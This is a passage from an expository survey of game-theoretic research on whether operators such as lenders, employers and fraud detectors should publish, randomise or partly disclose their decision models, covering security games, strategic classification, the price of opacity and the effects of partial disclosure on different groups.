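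The operator could lose much more from revealing its choice than the equilibrium figures indicate, even though the points above suggest that the loss is small or doubtful. The blind game assumes that the attacker has worked out the operator's odds, which real attackers may not have done. According to Fenaux and colleagues, earlier evaluations of these attacks used only undefended surrogates. An attacker who did the same would get 30.01 against a defended ImageNet model. Learning that the model had a defence would raise this by 6.40 points to 36.41, and on CIFAR-10 the gain would be 13.79 points. Keeping the policy secret does protect the operator against such an attacker, at least until the attacker tries a defended surrogate.

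### When the operator doesn't know whether anyone is watching

Most conflicts between operators and attackers aren't zero-sum. A thief who copies the lender's model, for example, may gain much less than the lender loses. Even so, a leader that can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, because it can commit to the strategy it would have played in that equilibrium. This assumes that a follower with several best responses picks the one the leader prefers, which a small change to the odds can usually ensure. So an operator that knows the payoffs never loses by publishing well-chosen odds.

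However, the best odds to publish may differ from the best odds to use in secret, so an operator that doesn't know whether the attacker is watching may not know which to use. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) studies this problem for airport police and air marshals. In a security game, a defender has too few patrols to cover every target, and an attacker chooses one target to strike. Covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, though not necessarily by the same amount. Los Angeles airport used a system based on such games to randomise its checkpoints and dog patrols.

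In a game where a patrol that can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is provably also a Nash strategy. The defender can therefore plan as if the attacker were watching, and its strategy will still be an equilibrium strategy if the attacker is not.

The proof relies on all the defender's Nash strategies in a security game being minimax strategies, which minimize the attacker's best available payoff. Suppose a Stackelberg strategy left the attacker with more than this minimum. Under the condition, the defender could then rearrange its patrols to cover all of the attacker's favourite targets more heavily without making any other target more attractive. The attacker would still strike one of the favourites, and the defender would be better off, so the original strategy can't have been the best commitment.

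The airport patrols meet this condition because each covers a single target. Air marshals don't, since a marshal who flies out has to fly back, and so covers both flights or neither. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with four targets and one patrol, which can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Targets 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff, covered / uncovered | 10 / 9 | −2 / −3 | 1 / 0 |
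| Attacker's payoff, covered / uncovered | 2 / 5 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 |

The defender wants the attacker to strike target 1. If the attacker is watching, the defender covers the first pair only half the time, which makes targets 1 and 2 equally attractive. The attacker then strikes target 1, and the defender gets 9.5. If the attacker isn't watching, the defender can't influence the choice of target. The attacker would never strike targets 3 or 4, so the defender covers the first pair all the time. The attacker then strikes target 2, and the defender gets −2, which is 11.5 less than when the attacker is watching.

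Korzhyk and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. When the attacker could strike only one target, the defender's Stackelberg strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games. It failed much more often when the attacker could strike two or three targets at once. A lender may be closer to the second case, since an attacker could use the same queries to copy the model and to look for people in its training data.

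The paper also proposes a model in which the attacker observes the defender's odds with some probability and otherwise chooses without seeing them. A strategy that is both a Stackelberg and a Nash strategy remains an equilibrium strategy whatever that probability is. If no strategy is both, the defender's best choice may be neither a Stackelberg nor a Nash strategy. Defenders can also keep other information secret, such as how many patrols they have. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo et al., 2017) found that either secrecy or public commitment could be better for the defender, depending on the payoffs.

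### Randomising the features in fraud detection

*Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*, presented by Tan, Zhao and colleagues at the NDSS security conference in 2026, describes GAMER, a fraud detector built around a mixed strategy. GAMER randomly chooses which features of a transaction to use. Fraudsters can falsify features to get their transactions approved, but this costs them money. For example, if a detector trusts older accounts more, a fraudster can buy a six-month-old account for about $42, compared with $21 for a new one.

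GAMER treats each feature as a separate zero-sum game. Let *C* be the cost of falsifying the feature and Δ*U* the fraudster's gain from doing so if the detector uses it. If the detector uses the feature with probability *p*, falsifying it earns the fraudster *p*Δ*U* − *C* on average. The fraudster breaks even at *p* = *C*/Δ*U*, so the detector uses the feature with probability

*p* = min(1, *C*/Δ*U*).

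It always uses features when falsifying them would leave the attacker worse off, and it uses easily falsified features less often. Treating the features separately keeps the calculation simple, but it assumes that falsifying one doesn't change the benefit of falsifying another.

An example in the paper has a single feature, which costs $4 to falsify, and a fraudster who gains $50 from each success. If the detector always uses the feature, the fraudster falsifies it and averages $14.80 per attempt. If the detector never uses it, the fraudster averages $12.50. Under the formula, the detector uses the feature with a probability of 47.4%, which reduces the average to $11.48. The paper gives 45.15% and $11.34, but this is a slip, because the fraudster could then get $11.53 by leaving the feature alone. The paper also measures the benefit of randomising against the $14.80. Compared with dropping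 the feature, randomising lowers the fraudster's average by about $1.02. The detector would lose this benefit if the fraudster could see each draw.

The full system combines a model that uses all the features with one that is trained and run on random subsets of them. When their scores differ by more than a threshold, GAMER treats the difference as a sign of falsified features and relies on the second model, unless the first has already flagged the transaction as fraud.

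Tan and colleagues tested GAMER on two months of transactions from a large online payment company, including a wave of attacks in January 2023 that doubled the company's loss rate. The company's security experts sorted 302 features into three groups by the cost of falsifying them, and the detector used the groups with probabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.65. In a day-by-day comparison, GAMER's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, was on average 67.5% higher than that of the model using all the features. In another comparison, with the same company's data and the same type of model, the score rose by only 24.7%, from 0.534 to 0.666.

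In simulations, the system didn't need accurate costs, since perturbing them by up to 300% lowered the F1 score by only 6.5% on average. Solving the game still helped, because the calculated probabilities gave F1 scores up to 16.43% higher than a baseline that used each feature half the time.

The company's transactions can show that GAMER copes with falsified features, but not that it deters anyone from falsifying them, because the fraudsters were responding to the company's older system. The evidence for deterrence is a brief report on GAMER's deployment, which says fraudsters' estimated costs rose by about 20% and daily attack attempts fell by 10–20%. The paper doesn't describe how the company measured either figure or whether anything else changed at the same time.

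Tan and colleagues didn't test the effect of the company publishing its probabilities. In their model, publishing them would do no harm, because a fraudster who knew them could at best break even by falsifying a feature. Publishing might even help, because a fraudster who wrongly believed that the detector always used a feature would still falsify it.

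## Publishing the whole model or hiding it

A lender reveals the most when it publishes its formula and cut-off. Most research on this option is about strategic applicants, not attackers. The lender wants to know whether its decisions will be better or worse if applicants know the rule.

### A rule that expects people to respond

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models spam filtering as a game in which the email provider commits to a filter and spammers then write their messages with that filter in mind. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) applies the same order of moves to people seeking loans, jobs and school places, and much of the later work builds on this version.

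In their full-information game, the operator knows how features are distributed among applicants, who is qualified, and what it would cost anyone to change their features from *x* to *x*′, written *c*(*x*, *x*′). It publishes a rule *f*, where *f*(*x*) is 1 for approval and −1 for refusal. The applicant then chooses the *x*′ that maximises

*f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′).

Approval is worth 2 more to an applicant than refusal. Applicants the rule already approves therefore do nothing. The others look for the lowest-cost change that would get them approved and make it if it costs less than 2. The operator's payoff is the share of applicants it classifies correctly, judged by their original features, so in this model changing features never makes an applicant more qualified.

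Suppose a lender judges applicants on a single rating, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Applicants who start above 0 will repay. Raising a rating by 1 costs 1, and approval is worth 2 to each applicant. If the lender publishes a cut-off of 0, everyone between −2 and 0 raises their rating to 0, and the lender wrongly approves 47.7% of all applicants. If it publishes a cut-off of 2 instead, only people who start above 0 can reach it for less than 2, so the lender approves exactly those who will repay. But the 47.7% of applicants who start between 0 and 2 then have to spend an average of 1.28 each to be approved.

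The same method works whenever costs are "separable", meaning that they have the form

*c*(*x*, *x*′) = max{0, *c*₂(*x*′) − *c*₁(*x*)}.

In the simplest case *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the same function, which gives every set of features a value, and the cost of moving to a set with a higher value is the difference between the two. The best rule is a cut-off on this value, and Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding it from labelled examples. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) argues that such costs are unrealistic because they make it free to move between any two sets of features in at least one direction. A borrower could swap a long credit history for a high income at no cost if the two had the same value. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. *On the Computational Complexity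 of Performative Prediction* (2026) still treats the best rule as too hard to compute and defines a locally optimal one instead.

The published rule can also be random. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) lets the operator publish a probability of approval for each set of features. In the rating example, the lender could refuse everyone below −1, approve everyone above 1 and raise the probability evenly in between. Moving up by 1 would cost 1 and increase the chance of approval by at most a half, which is worth 1, so nobody would gain by moving. Good borrowers would no longer have to spend money to prove they are good, but the lender would get about 18% of its decisions wrong.

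### Two measures that point in opposite directions

*Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) defines the price of transparency as the designer's cost when the algorithm is transparent divided by the cost when it is not, so a value above 1 favours hiding the algorithm. Later work defines the price of opacity as the prediction error with the classifier hidden minus the error with it published, so a positive value favours publishing.

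In one example from Akyol and colleagues, a professor writes a reference for a student. The student's true quality is *X*, and the professor wants the hiring committee to believe it is *X* + Θ, where Θ is the professor's bias. The committee sorts candidates into *k* groups and wants to minimize the squared error. The order of play is the reverse of the lender's game, because the professor first commits to a way of exaggerating and the committee then responds. Exaggeration carries no direct penalty, but the committee would discount the word of a professor who exaggerated too much. In equilibrium the professor reports *X* + αΘ, where α depends on how variable the bias is and how closely it is correlated with quality.

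Let *d* be the share of the variation in quality that the committee can no longer recover because of the exaggeration, and *q* the share it would lose anyway by sorting truthful reports into only *k* groups. With normally distributed quality and bias, the formula in the paper reduces to

price of transparency = (*d* + *q*(1 − *d*))/*q*.

If the bias is as variable as quality and independent of it, α is 0.618 and *d* is 0.276. The error is then about 1.48 times its value under truthful reporting with two groups, and 3.08 times with four. The ratio is so much higher with four groups partly because the error under truthful reporting is small. The extra error with four groups is only 0.24 of the variance, compared with 0.18 with two.

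This price can never be below 1, because Akyol and colleagues assume that everyone reports truthfully when the algorithm is hidden. It measures how much damage exaggeration can do, but it can't show that publishing is a good idea, because that would require a model of what people do when they don't know the rule.

### Applicants who have to guess

Hardt and colleagues wrote that secrecy is "not a robust solution", since the details may leak and outsiders can often learn the rule from its decisions. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, include this kind of learning in their game. They point to Germany, where volunteers collected data from the public to try to reverse-engineer the secret credit-scoring algorithm of the agency SCHUFA.

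In their model, each applicant sees the features of *m* other people and the decisions they received. She trains her own estimate of the rule, *f̂*, and changes her features as if *f̂* were correct. The lender uses the robust rule *f* that it would have published, and hopes that *f̂* is close enough for the rule to keep working. If err(*f*, *g*) is the share of wrong decisions when the lender applies *f* and applicants respond to *g*, the price of opacity is

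err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*).

Small mistakes by applicants about the model can greatly increase the lender's error, because people usually change their features no more than they think they need to. In the rating example, suppose everyone believes that the cut-off is 1.9 when it is really 2. Only 0.6% of applicants have ratings between the two. But the good borrowers below 1.9 raise their ratings only to 1.9, and those between 1.9 and 2 do nothing. The lender refuses all of them, so its error rises from zero to 47.7%. If everyone believes instead that the cut-off is 2.1, most good borrowers raise their ratings slightly more than they need to and get their loans. Only those between 0 and 0.1, who are 4% of applicants, decide that approval isn't worth the effort.

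Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose decision depends on whether the rule is hidden the enlargement set, *E*. They prove that everyone in *E* would be approved if the rule were published and is refused when it is hidden. For the qualified members of *E*, hiding the rule causes an error, and for the unqualified ones it corrects an error. The price of opacity is therefore the share of applicants who are in *E* and qualified, minus the share who are in *E* and unqualified. The second share can't be larger than err(*f*, *f*), because the published rule gets all of those people wrong. It follows that the price of opacity is at least P(*E*) − 2err(*f*, *f*), and so must be positive if

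P(*E*) > 2err(*f*, *f*).

For example, if the published rule is wrong about 5% of applicants, publishing is better whenever hiding the rule would change the outcome for more than 10%. If fewer people are affected, either publishing or hiding may be better, and Ghalme and colleagues found examples of both.

One simulation used the rating example with 5,000 people. The price of opacity was about 0.5 when applicants saw only a few past decisions. It levelled off at about 0.3 once they saw around 100, even though they could then estimate the rule very accurately. A second simulation used 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, and six features that borrowers could change, such as card utilisation and the amount requested. The price of opacity was about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few decisions and still about 4 points when they saw 4,096. When applicants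 saw few decisions, hiding the rule caused the lender to refuse roughly half of the qualified borrowers it would otherwise have approved.

The Prosper data include a social network, so Ghalme and colleagues also simulated borrowers who learn from their friends and friends of friends. One simulated borrower would have been approved if she had left her application unchanged. But almost everyone she could learn from had been refused, so her estimate of the approval rule was badly wrong, and she changed her application in ways that got it refused. Secrecy does the most harm to people with few connections, because they have the least information to learn from.

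These simulations probably exaggerate the case for publishing. The applicants treat their estimates as certain, whereas a real borrower who thought the cut-off was about 1.9 might aim for 2.1 to be safe. The lender also keeps using a cut-off designed for people who know the rule. If applicants had no idea what the rule was and did nothing, the lender would make no mistakes with a secret cut-off of 0. Ghalme and colleagues also consider a lender that can predict how applicants will respond to a hidden rule, and show that it can learn a rule suited to that response. They think this is less realistic, because hiding the rule makes it harder for the lender to predict what applicants will do. Another limitation is that the "correct" answers in the Prosper data are the site's own risk scores, not records of whether borrowers repaid.

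### Making applicants prove themselves

In the models so far, applicants' effort is wasted. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) allows some of it to be useful. It models an employer and two types of applicant, high and low, whose type the employer can't observe directly. The employer sees two kinds of feature. A causal feature, such as education, makes a person better at the job. A correlational feature is more common among high types but doesn't improve their work. Applicants can acquire either kind through effort, and the causal one takes less effort for high types. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, so the employer can't commit in advance to a rule that it would later regret. It hires whoever is worth hiring, given which applicants end up with which features.

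An example with invented numbers shows how publishing can help the employer. Half the applicants are high types, worth 3 each to the employer, and half are low types, worth −4 each. A certain hobby is a correlational feature that 80% of high types and 20% of low types have. A professional qualification adds 2 to any applicant's value to the employer, and costs a high type 3 and a low type 5 to get. The job is worth 4 to any applicant.

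If the algorithm is hidden, applicants don't know that the hobby matters, and the employer hires those who have it. High types already get the job 80% of the time. A qualification would guarantee them the job, but that is worth only another 0.8 to them and the qualification costs 3, so they don't get one. If the employer publishes the algorithm and the hobby costs nothing to take up, everyone takes it up and the employer can no longer use it to tell applicants apart. Hiring at random would lose money, so the employer hires only people with the qualification. High types now get the qualification, and low types don't because it costs them more than the job is worth.

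| Average gain | Algorithm hidden | Algorithm published |
|---|---|---|
| Employer, per applicant | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| High-type applicant | 3.2 | 1 |
| Low-type applicant | 0.8 | 0 |

The employer gains 2.5 even though applicants gamed its best predictor until it was useless. Of that gain, 1 comes from the skills people learn while earning the qualification, and 1.5 comes from better selection, since the employer now hires every high type and no low types. Both types of applicant lose, because the low types no longer get hired by luck and the high types have to spend 3 to prove what the hobby used to prove for free.

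The result depends on the cost of the qualification. If it cost high types 4.5, nobody would get one. Publishing the model would then make the hobby uninformative without giving the employer another signal, and the employer's payoff would fall from 0.8 to zero.

Wang and colleagues find that publishing helps the firm under a broad set of conditions, including some in which the hidden algorithm relies mostly on correlational features that take almost no effort to fake. They also find conditions under which applicants gain. According to a Carnegie Mellon University summary, the study doesn't address other reasons for secrecy, such as privacy and competition. A firm worried about rivals copying its model would have to subtract the expected loss from the gain it gets by publishing.

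### Hiding which task will count

The case for secrecy is stronger when an operator wants people to make several kinds of effort and they prefer to make only one. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't tell which part the exam would cover. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models this idea with an employer and a worker who has two tasks. The employer wants both done, and the worker finds one easier, but the employer doesn't know which.

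Suppose pay rises linearly with performance on each task. If the employer pays the same rate for both, the worker does only the easier one. Paying more for the harder task would fix this if the employer knew which task each worker found harder. If the employer offered a choice of two contracts, workers would tend to pick the one with the higher rate for the task they already preferred. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of such transparent contracts gets both types of worker to put effort into both tasks.

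Instead, the employer can announce that a coin toss will decide which task earns the higher rate, and keep the result secret until the work is done. Suppose a worker has time for 10 units of task 1, and a unit of task 2 takes 10% longer. The employer will pay $100 a unit for whichever task wins the toss and nothing for the other. Doing only task 1 earns $1,000 or nothing, an average of $500. Producing 4.76 units of each earns $476 for certain. A worker who dislikes risk enough will accept the lower average and do both tasks.

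In the full model workers don't balance their efforts perfectly, and the employer has to pay them for the risk they still bear. A transparent contract is therefore better if the employer knows the worker's preference, if the worker isn't averse enough to risk, or if the employer doesn't much mind which task gets done. Ederer and colleagues find three situations in which the coin toss beats every transparent contract they consider. In the first, workers only slightly prefer one task. In the second, they are very averse to risk and the employer can measure performance accurately. In the third, errors in measuring the two tasks are either small or closely correlated, so basing pay more evenly on both measures would do little to reduce the worker's risk. These results depend on restricting contracts to straight-line pay, because a sufficiently complicated transparent contract could do better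 than the coin toss.

The employer here discloses everything except the result of the toss, like the operator in the previous section that published its odds but hid the draw. A lender could do the same by publishing two formulas and the odds of using each. If it instead kept both formulas secret, applicants would again have to guess.

### How much can people really game?

In Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, two law professors argue that governments and companies greatly overstate the danger of gaming. They give four conditions that must all hold before disclosure can seriously increase harmful gaming:

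- The algorithm relies on features that are only loosely related to what the operator really wants to know.
- The disclosure concerns features that people can change.
- Changing them is worth the cost, both individually and in combination.
- The change improves the prediction without making the person any more deserving.

The refused applicant from the first section shows how restrictive these conditions are. She can't undo a missed payment or quickly lengthen her credit history. She can reduce her utilisation, but the fourth condition holds only if she hides the debt instead of paying it off. Cofone and Strandburg add that some successful gaming is good for society. If an algorithm has learned to penalise names common in one ethnic group, an applicant who uses a different name corrects its mistake.

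Cofone and Strandburg also think operators have reasons to exaggerate the threat. A bank that relies on weak predictors can use gaming as an excuse to hide them instead of looking for better ones. The two accept that secrecy may be justified when all four conditions hold, unless the public benefits of disclosure outweigh the drawbacks of tolerating some gaming or switching to features that are harder to game. They regard law enforcement as a more difficult case, because a drunk driver who knows where the checkpoints are can take another road, whereas a loan applicant can't get the loan without being judged. They expect that operators can usually make a partial disclosure even when full disclosure would be harmful.

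Cofone and Strandburg expect the complexity of machine-learning models to protect them from gaming, since an applicant would have to work out how to change many features together. This argument seems weaker now that explanations are personal, because a counterfactual explanation shows the applicant which changes to make. Complexity does protect a model when the operator publishes a formula too complicated for people to use, but those people may also make the kinds of mistakes that Ghalme and colleagues found so harmful.

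### Why attackers are different

Hardt and colleagues rejected earlier zero-sum models because the operator and the applicant often want the same thing, as when a good student gets into a good college. But an attacker usually gains at the operator's expense, which undermines most of the arguments for publishing.

The price of opacity counts only prediction errors. If a competitor copies the lender's model, the lender still predicts just as well, so the copying doesn't affect the price of opacity. A lender could have a large positive price of opacity and still lose by publishing, because a published formula saves the competitor the trouble of extracting it.

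The argument can reverse for evasion. A lender may lose a good customer when an applicant guesses the rule wrongly, but it avoids a loss when a fraudster does. If everyone in the enlargement set is a fraudster, hiding the rule only turns wrong approvals into correct refusals, so the price of opacity can't be positive. Attackers also don't produce anything like the qualification in the hiring example. The worker's coin toss works by exposing a person to risk, but an attacker who can try hundreds of times faces little risk, because good and bad luck average out. Randomising can still deter such an attacker, as in the fraud detector GAMER, but only by making attacks less profitable on average.

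The robust cut-off is more promising because it makes cheating not worth the effort, whatever the motive. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even with a rough estimate of the spammers' costs. But the method assumes that the operator knows what approval is worth to the people it wants to keep out. In the rating example, a fraudster who never intends to repay might value a loan at 5 instead of 2, and could then profitably reach the cut-off of 2 from any rating above −3. To keep out every such fraudster below 0, the lender would have to raise the cut-off to 5. Honest applicants, who still value the loan at 2, could reach it only from ratings above 3, so the lender would refuse 99.7% of the people who would have repaid.

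## Revealing part of the model to everyone

A lender that doesn't want to publish its formula can still tell every applicant something about it, such as which features count most. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models this kind of disclosure, which lies between publishing the formula and keeping it secret, the two extremes compared in the price of opacity. The model deals with strategic applicants, not attackers.

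### Disclosure as a set of possible models

The operator uses a fixed classifier *h*, which gives 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Applicants don't know *h*, but they share a prior π, which assigns a probability to every classifier they think the operator might be using. The operator knows this prior. It publishes a set *H* of classifiers, which must contain *h*. Applicants then rule out everything outside *H* and scale up the remaining probabilities:

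π(*h*′ | *H*) = π(*h*′)/π(*H*) for each *h*′ in *H*.

An applicant with features *x* changes them to the *x*′ that maximises

P(*h*′(*x*′) = 1 | *H*) − *c*(*x*, *x*′),

which is her chance of approval minus the cost of the change. Approval is worth 1 here, compared with 2 in the model by Hardt and colleagues. Let BR(*x*, *H*) be her best response, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if she is qualified and 0 if she isn't. The operator chooses *H* to maximise its accuracy on a randomly chosen applicant,

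*U*(*H*) = P(*h*(BR(*x*, *H*)) = *f*(*x*)).

This is a Stackelberg game in which the operator moves first and decides only what to reveal about the model. As in most work on strategic classification, people never become more qualified by changing their features.

Ordinary statements about a model can be translated into sets:

| What the lender tells everyone | Classifiers left in *H* |
|---|---|
| Nothing | All those that applicants consider possible |
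| "We don't consider collateral" | Those that give collateral no weight |
| "These *k* features matter most" | Those in which these features have the largest weights |
| "A missed payment adds 3 to your score" | Those with this weight for a missed payment |
| The formula and the cut-off | Only *h* |

One statement reveals at least as much as another if every formula consistent with it is also consistent with the other. The statements about collateral and missed payments can't be ranked, since each is consistent with some formulas that the other rules out. If a lender publishes both, applicants can narrow the possibilities to the formulas consistent with both statements.

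### An example with two types of applicant

In an example from Cohen and colleagues, two-thirds of applicants are qualified and share one set of features, and the other third are unqualified and share another. An unqualified applicant can acquire the qualified features at a cost of 3/4. The reverse change costs 2. Applicants consider three classifiers equally likely:

| Classifier | Qualified features | Unqualified features |
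|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ (in use) | Approve | Refuse |
| *h*₂ | Refuse | Approve |
| *h*₃ | Refuse | Refuse |

Qualified applicants never change, because approval isn't worth 2 to them. What the unqualified ones do depends on the disclosure:

| Published set | Payoff from staying | Payoff from changing | Lender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | 0 | 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 | 2/3 |
| *h*₁, *h*₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4 | 1 |
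| *h*₁, *h*₃ | 0 | 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4 | 1 |
| All three | 1/3 | 1/3 − 3/4 = −5/12 | 1 |

If the lender fully discloses *h*₁, the unqualified applicants accept a cost of 3/4 to guarantee approval, and the lender gets a third of its decisions wrong. *h*₁ is still its best choice under full disclosure, because *h*₂ would get every decision wrong and *h*₃ would get two-thirds wrong. If the lender says only that it uses *h*₁ or *h*₂, changing isn't worth the cost to those applicants, and every decision is correct.

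The paper uses the example to show that partial disclosure can beat full disclosure. But disclosing nothing also gives perfect accuracy, as the last row shows, so the example isn't an argument for disclosing part of the model.

### When a partial disclosure beats both extremes

Another example in the paper does support that argument. Half of the applicants are unqualified and have a score of 0, and the other half are qualified and have a score of 0.4. Raising a score by 1 costs 1. The lender's cut-off is 0.5, but applicants think it is 0.1 with probability 20%, 0.5 with probability 10% and 0.7 with probability 70%.

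| What the lender says about the cut-off | Unqualified applicants move to | Qualified applicants move to | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| Nothing | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1/2 |
| It is 0.1 or 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

After the partial disclosure, applicants believe the cut-off is 0.1 with probability 2/3. An unqualified applicant gets 2/3 − 0.1 = 0.57 from aiming for 0.1 and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 from aiming for 0.5, so she aims for 0.1 and the lender refuses her. A qualified applicant is already above 0.1 and gives up another 0.1 of her payoff to be certain of meeting the cut-off.

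The disclosure works by giving unqualified applicants an easier but wrong target, which can waste a lot of effort. In a third example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, applicants need 1.9 to be qualified, and the cut-off is 2. Applicants think there is a 90% chance that the cut-off is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2. If the lender says nothing, its accuracy is 100%, compared with 55% if it publishes the cut-off. But everyone who starts between 0.9 and 1.8 raises their score to 1.8 and is refused. These applicants are 45% of the total, and their wasted effort averages 0.45 each, almost half of what a loan is worth to them.

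A lender that can choose its cut-off freely may not need partial disclosure. If people need a score of *f* to be qualified, the lender can publish a cut-off of *f* + 1, which only people who start above *f* will think worth reaching. This is the robust cut-off from the previous section, adjusted for an approval worth 1. In the third example it would be 2.9, but scores stop at 2. In the example with three cut-offs it would be 1.3, which isn't among the lender's options. Partial disclosure helps in these cases because the lender can't use the robust cut-off.

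### Finding the best disclosure

Cohen and colleagues work out the best disclosure for models with a single score, assuming the cut-off *h* is at least as high as *f*. The problem is NP-hard if the prior can take any form.

The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly half the total. Suppose applicants need a score of 0 to be qualified and the cut-off is 2/3. Applicants give this cut-off a probability of 1/2 and divide the rest among many decoys, which are cut-offs above 100, too high to be worth reaching for anyone who starts near 2/3. The lender wants applicants to be exactly 2/3 sure of the true cut-off, because then only those who start above 0 will move up to it. It must therefore publish decoys whose prior probabilities add up to exactly 1/4, and finding them is as hard as subset sum.

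The problem is easy if applicants think the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere between *a* and *b*. The lender then publishes a narrower range, from *c* to *d*. If this range is at least 1 wide, nobody moves, because each step up costs at least as much as it adds to the chance of approval. If it is narrower than 1, everyone who starts between *d* − 1 and *d* moves all the way to *d*. So when *b* − *a* is less than 1, only the top of the range matters, and the best choice is

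*d* = min(*b*, max(*h*, *f* + 1)).

When *b* − *a* is 1 or more, the lender compares the best range narrower than 1 with saying nothing.

For example, suppose *f* is 0.5, *h* is 1.2 and applicants expect a cut-off between 0.9 and 1.7. If the lender publishes 1.2, everyone above 0.2 reaches it, including unqualified people between 0.2 and 0.5. If the lender says nothing, applicants aim for 1.7, and qualified people between 0.5 and 0.7 give up. If it announces a range from 0.9 to 1.5, all the qualified applicants move and no one else does, so the lender makes no mistakes. Applicants would behave the same way if the lender raised its cut-off to 1.5 and published that.

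The problem is also tractable when the prior gives *n* separate cut-offs equal probability. The lender's accuracy depends only on the lowest starting score from which applicants reach the true cut-off. If the lender publishes ℓ cut-offs, this score must equal one of the possible cut-offs minus *j*/ℓ, where *j* is a whole number no larger than ℓ. The algorithm tries each combination and takes on the order of *n*³ steps. With 50 cut-offs, *n*³ is 125,000, while the lender could publish more than 500 trillion different sets.

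Applicants also have a hard problem, because they must decide which of the *n* possible classifiers to satisfy. Cohen and colleagues prove that this can take on the order of 2ⁿ/√*n* calls to a procedure that finds the easiest way to satisfy a given combination, even with only two features. They give faster methods for linear classifiers with few features and for cases where preparing for one test makes it easier to prepare for others. But ordinary borrowers are unlikely to make these calculations, so a disclosure designed for people who calculate perfectly may affect them differently.

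### Lenders that mind one kind of mistake more

Accuracy gives equal weight to a bad loan and a lost customer. If the lender only wants to avoid refusing qualified applicants, full disclosure is always optimal in the single-score model. Applicants who know the cut-off know that reaching it guarantees approval, so anyone who would reach it after a vaguer statement would also do so after full disclosure.

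The same reasoning applies to unqualified applicants, so full disclosure can never lead to fewer wrong approvals than saying nothing. A lender that loses far more from a default than it earns from a good loan therefore has a reason to be vague, though how vague depends on the case. Cohen and colleagues give one example in which full disclosure prevents all wrong approvals and another in which saying nothing does. In the example with cut-offs of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7, neither full disclosure nor saying nothing prevents any wrong approvals, and only the partial disclosure works.

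### Noise and the gap between groups

Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, study what partial disclosure does to groups for whom changing features is more or less expensive. The operator scores people with a linear formula whose weights are θ. Each applicant sees

*S* = θ + σ*Z*,

where *Z* is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The operator chooses σ. Zero means full disclosure, and a higher value reveals less. A noisy weight is usually a wrong weight, so unlike a published set that contains *h*, this disclosure isn't strictly true.

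A naive applicant takes the signal at face value. With one feature, suppose that changing it by Δ costs *a*Δ²/2, where *a* is lower for the advantaged group. The naive applicant changes it by *S*/*a*. On average her score rises by θ²/*a* and she pays (θ² + σ²)/(2*a*), so her net gain is

(θ² − σ²)/(2*a*).

The noise doesn't change the average rise in scores, so the gap in scores stays the same. But the gap in net gains narrows as σ increases. When σ is larger than θ, everyone loses on average by responding, and the advantaged group loses more because it makes bigger changes. This reversed gap can grow without limit.

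Avasarala and colleagues point out that an operator could choose a noise level that equalizes the two groups' net gains, but that both groups gain most under full disclosure. In their two-feature example, full disclosure gives the advantaged group a net gain of 0.375 and the disadvantaged group 0.167. The gains are equal when σ is about 0.67, but each is then only 0.034, so the disadvantaged group loses about four-fifths of its gain.

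Bayesian applicants combine the signal with a prior belief. If the prior variance of each weight is γ², they give the signal a weight of

β = γ²/(γ² + σ²)

and their prior a weight of 1 − β. They mostly ignore a very noisy signal, so the gaps stay bounded. The gap in scores moves steadily in one direction as noise increases. It usually narrows, but it can widen if applicants' prior greatly overestimates the weights.

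As noise increases, the gap in net gains can narrow and then widen again. With one feature, a Bayesian applicant's average net gain is θ² minus the average squared error of her estimate of θ, all divided by 2*a*. Suppose θ is 1, and her prior has mean 1 and variance 1. Her estimate is exact without noise, because she sees the weight itself, and also with extreme noise, because she relies on her prior, which happens to be right. When σ is 1, she gives equal weight to her prior and the noisy signal, and her average squared error is 0.25. Both groups' gains, and the gap between them, are therefore 25% smaller than at either extreme. Avasarala and colleagues find that the gap in net gains is often smallest at an intermediate level of transparency, but in their model with a shared prior, that level never leaves the disadvantaged group better off than full disclosure would.

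Fuller disclosure can also reduce inequality if the groups start out knowing different things. Salaried employees may know how a lender treats steady income, while gig workers may know how it treats irregular cash flow. If the two groups have the same costs, full disclosure removes the gap. The study covers only linear scores and normally distributed noise. It also doesn't model the operator's accuracy, so an operator can't use it to check whether the noise that narrows a gap would also improve its decisions.

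### What applicants believe

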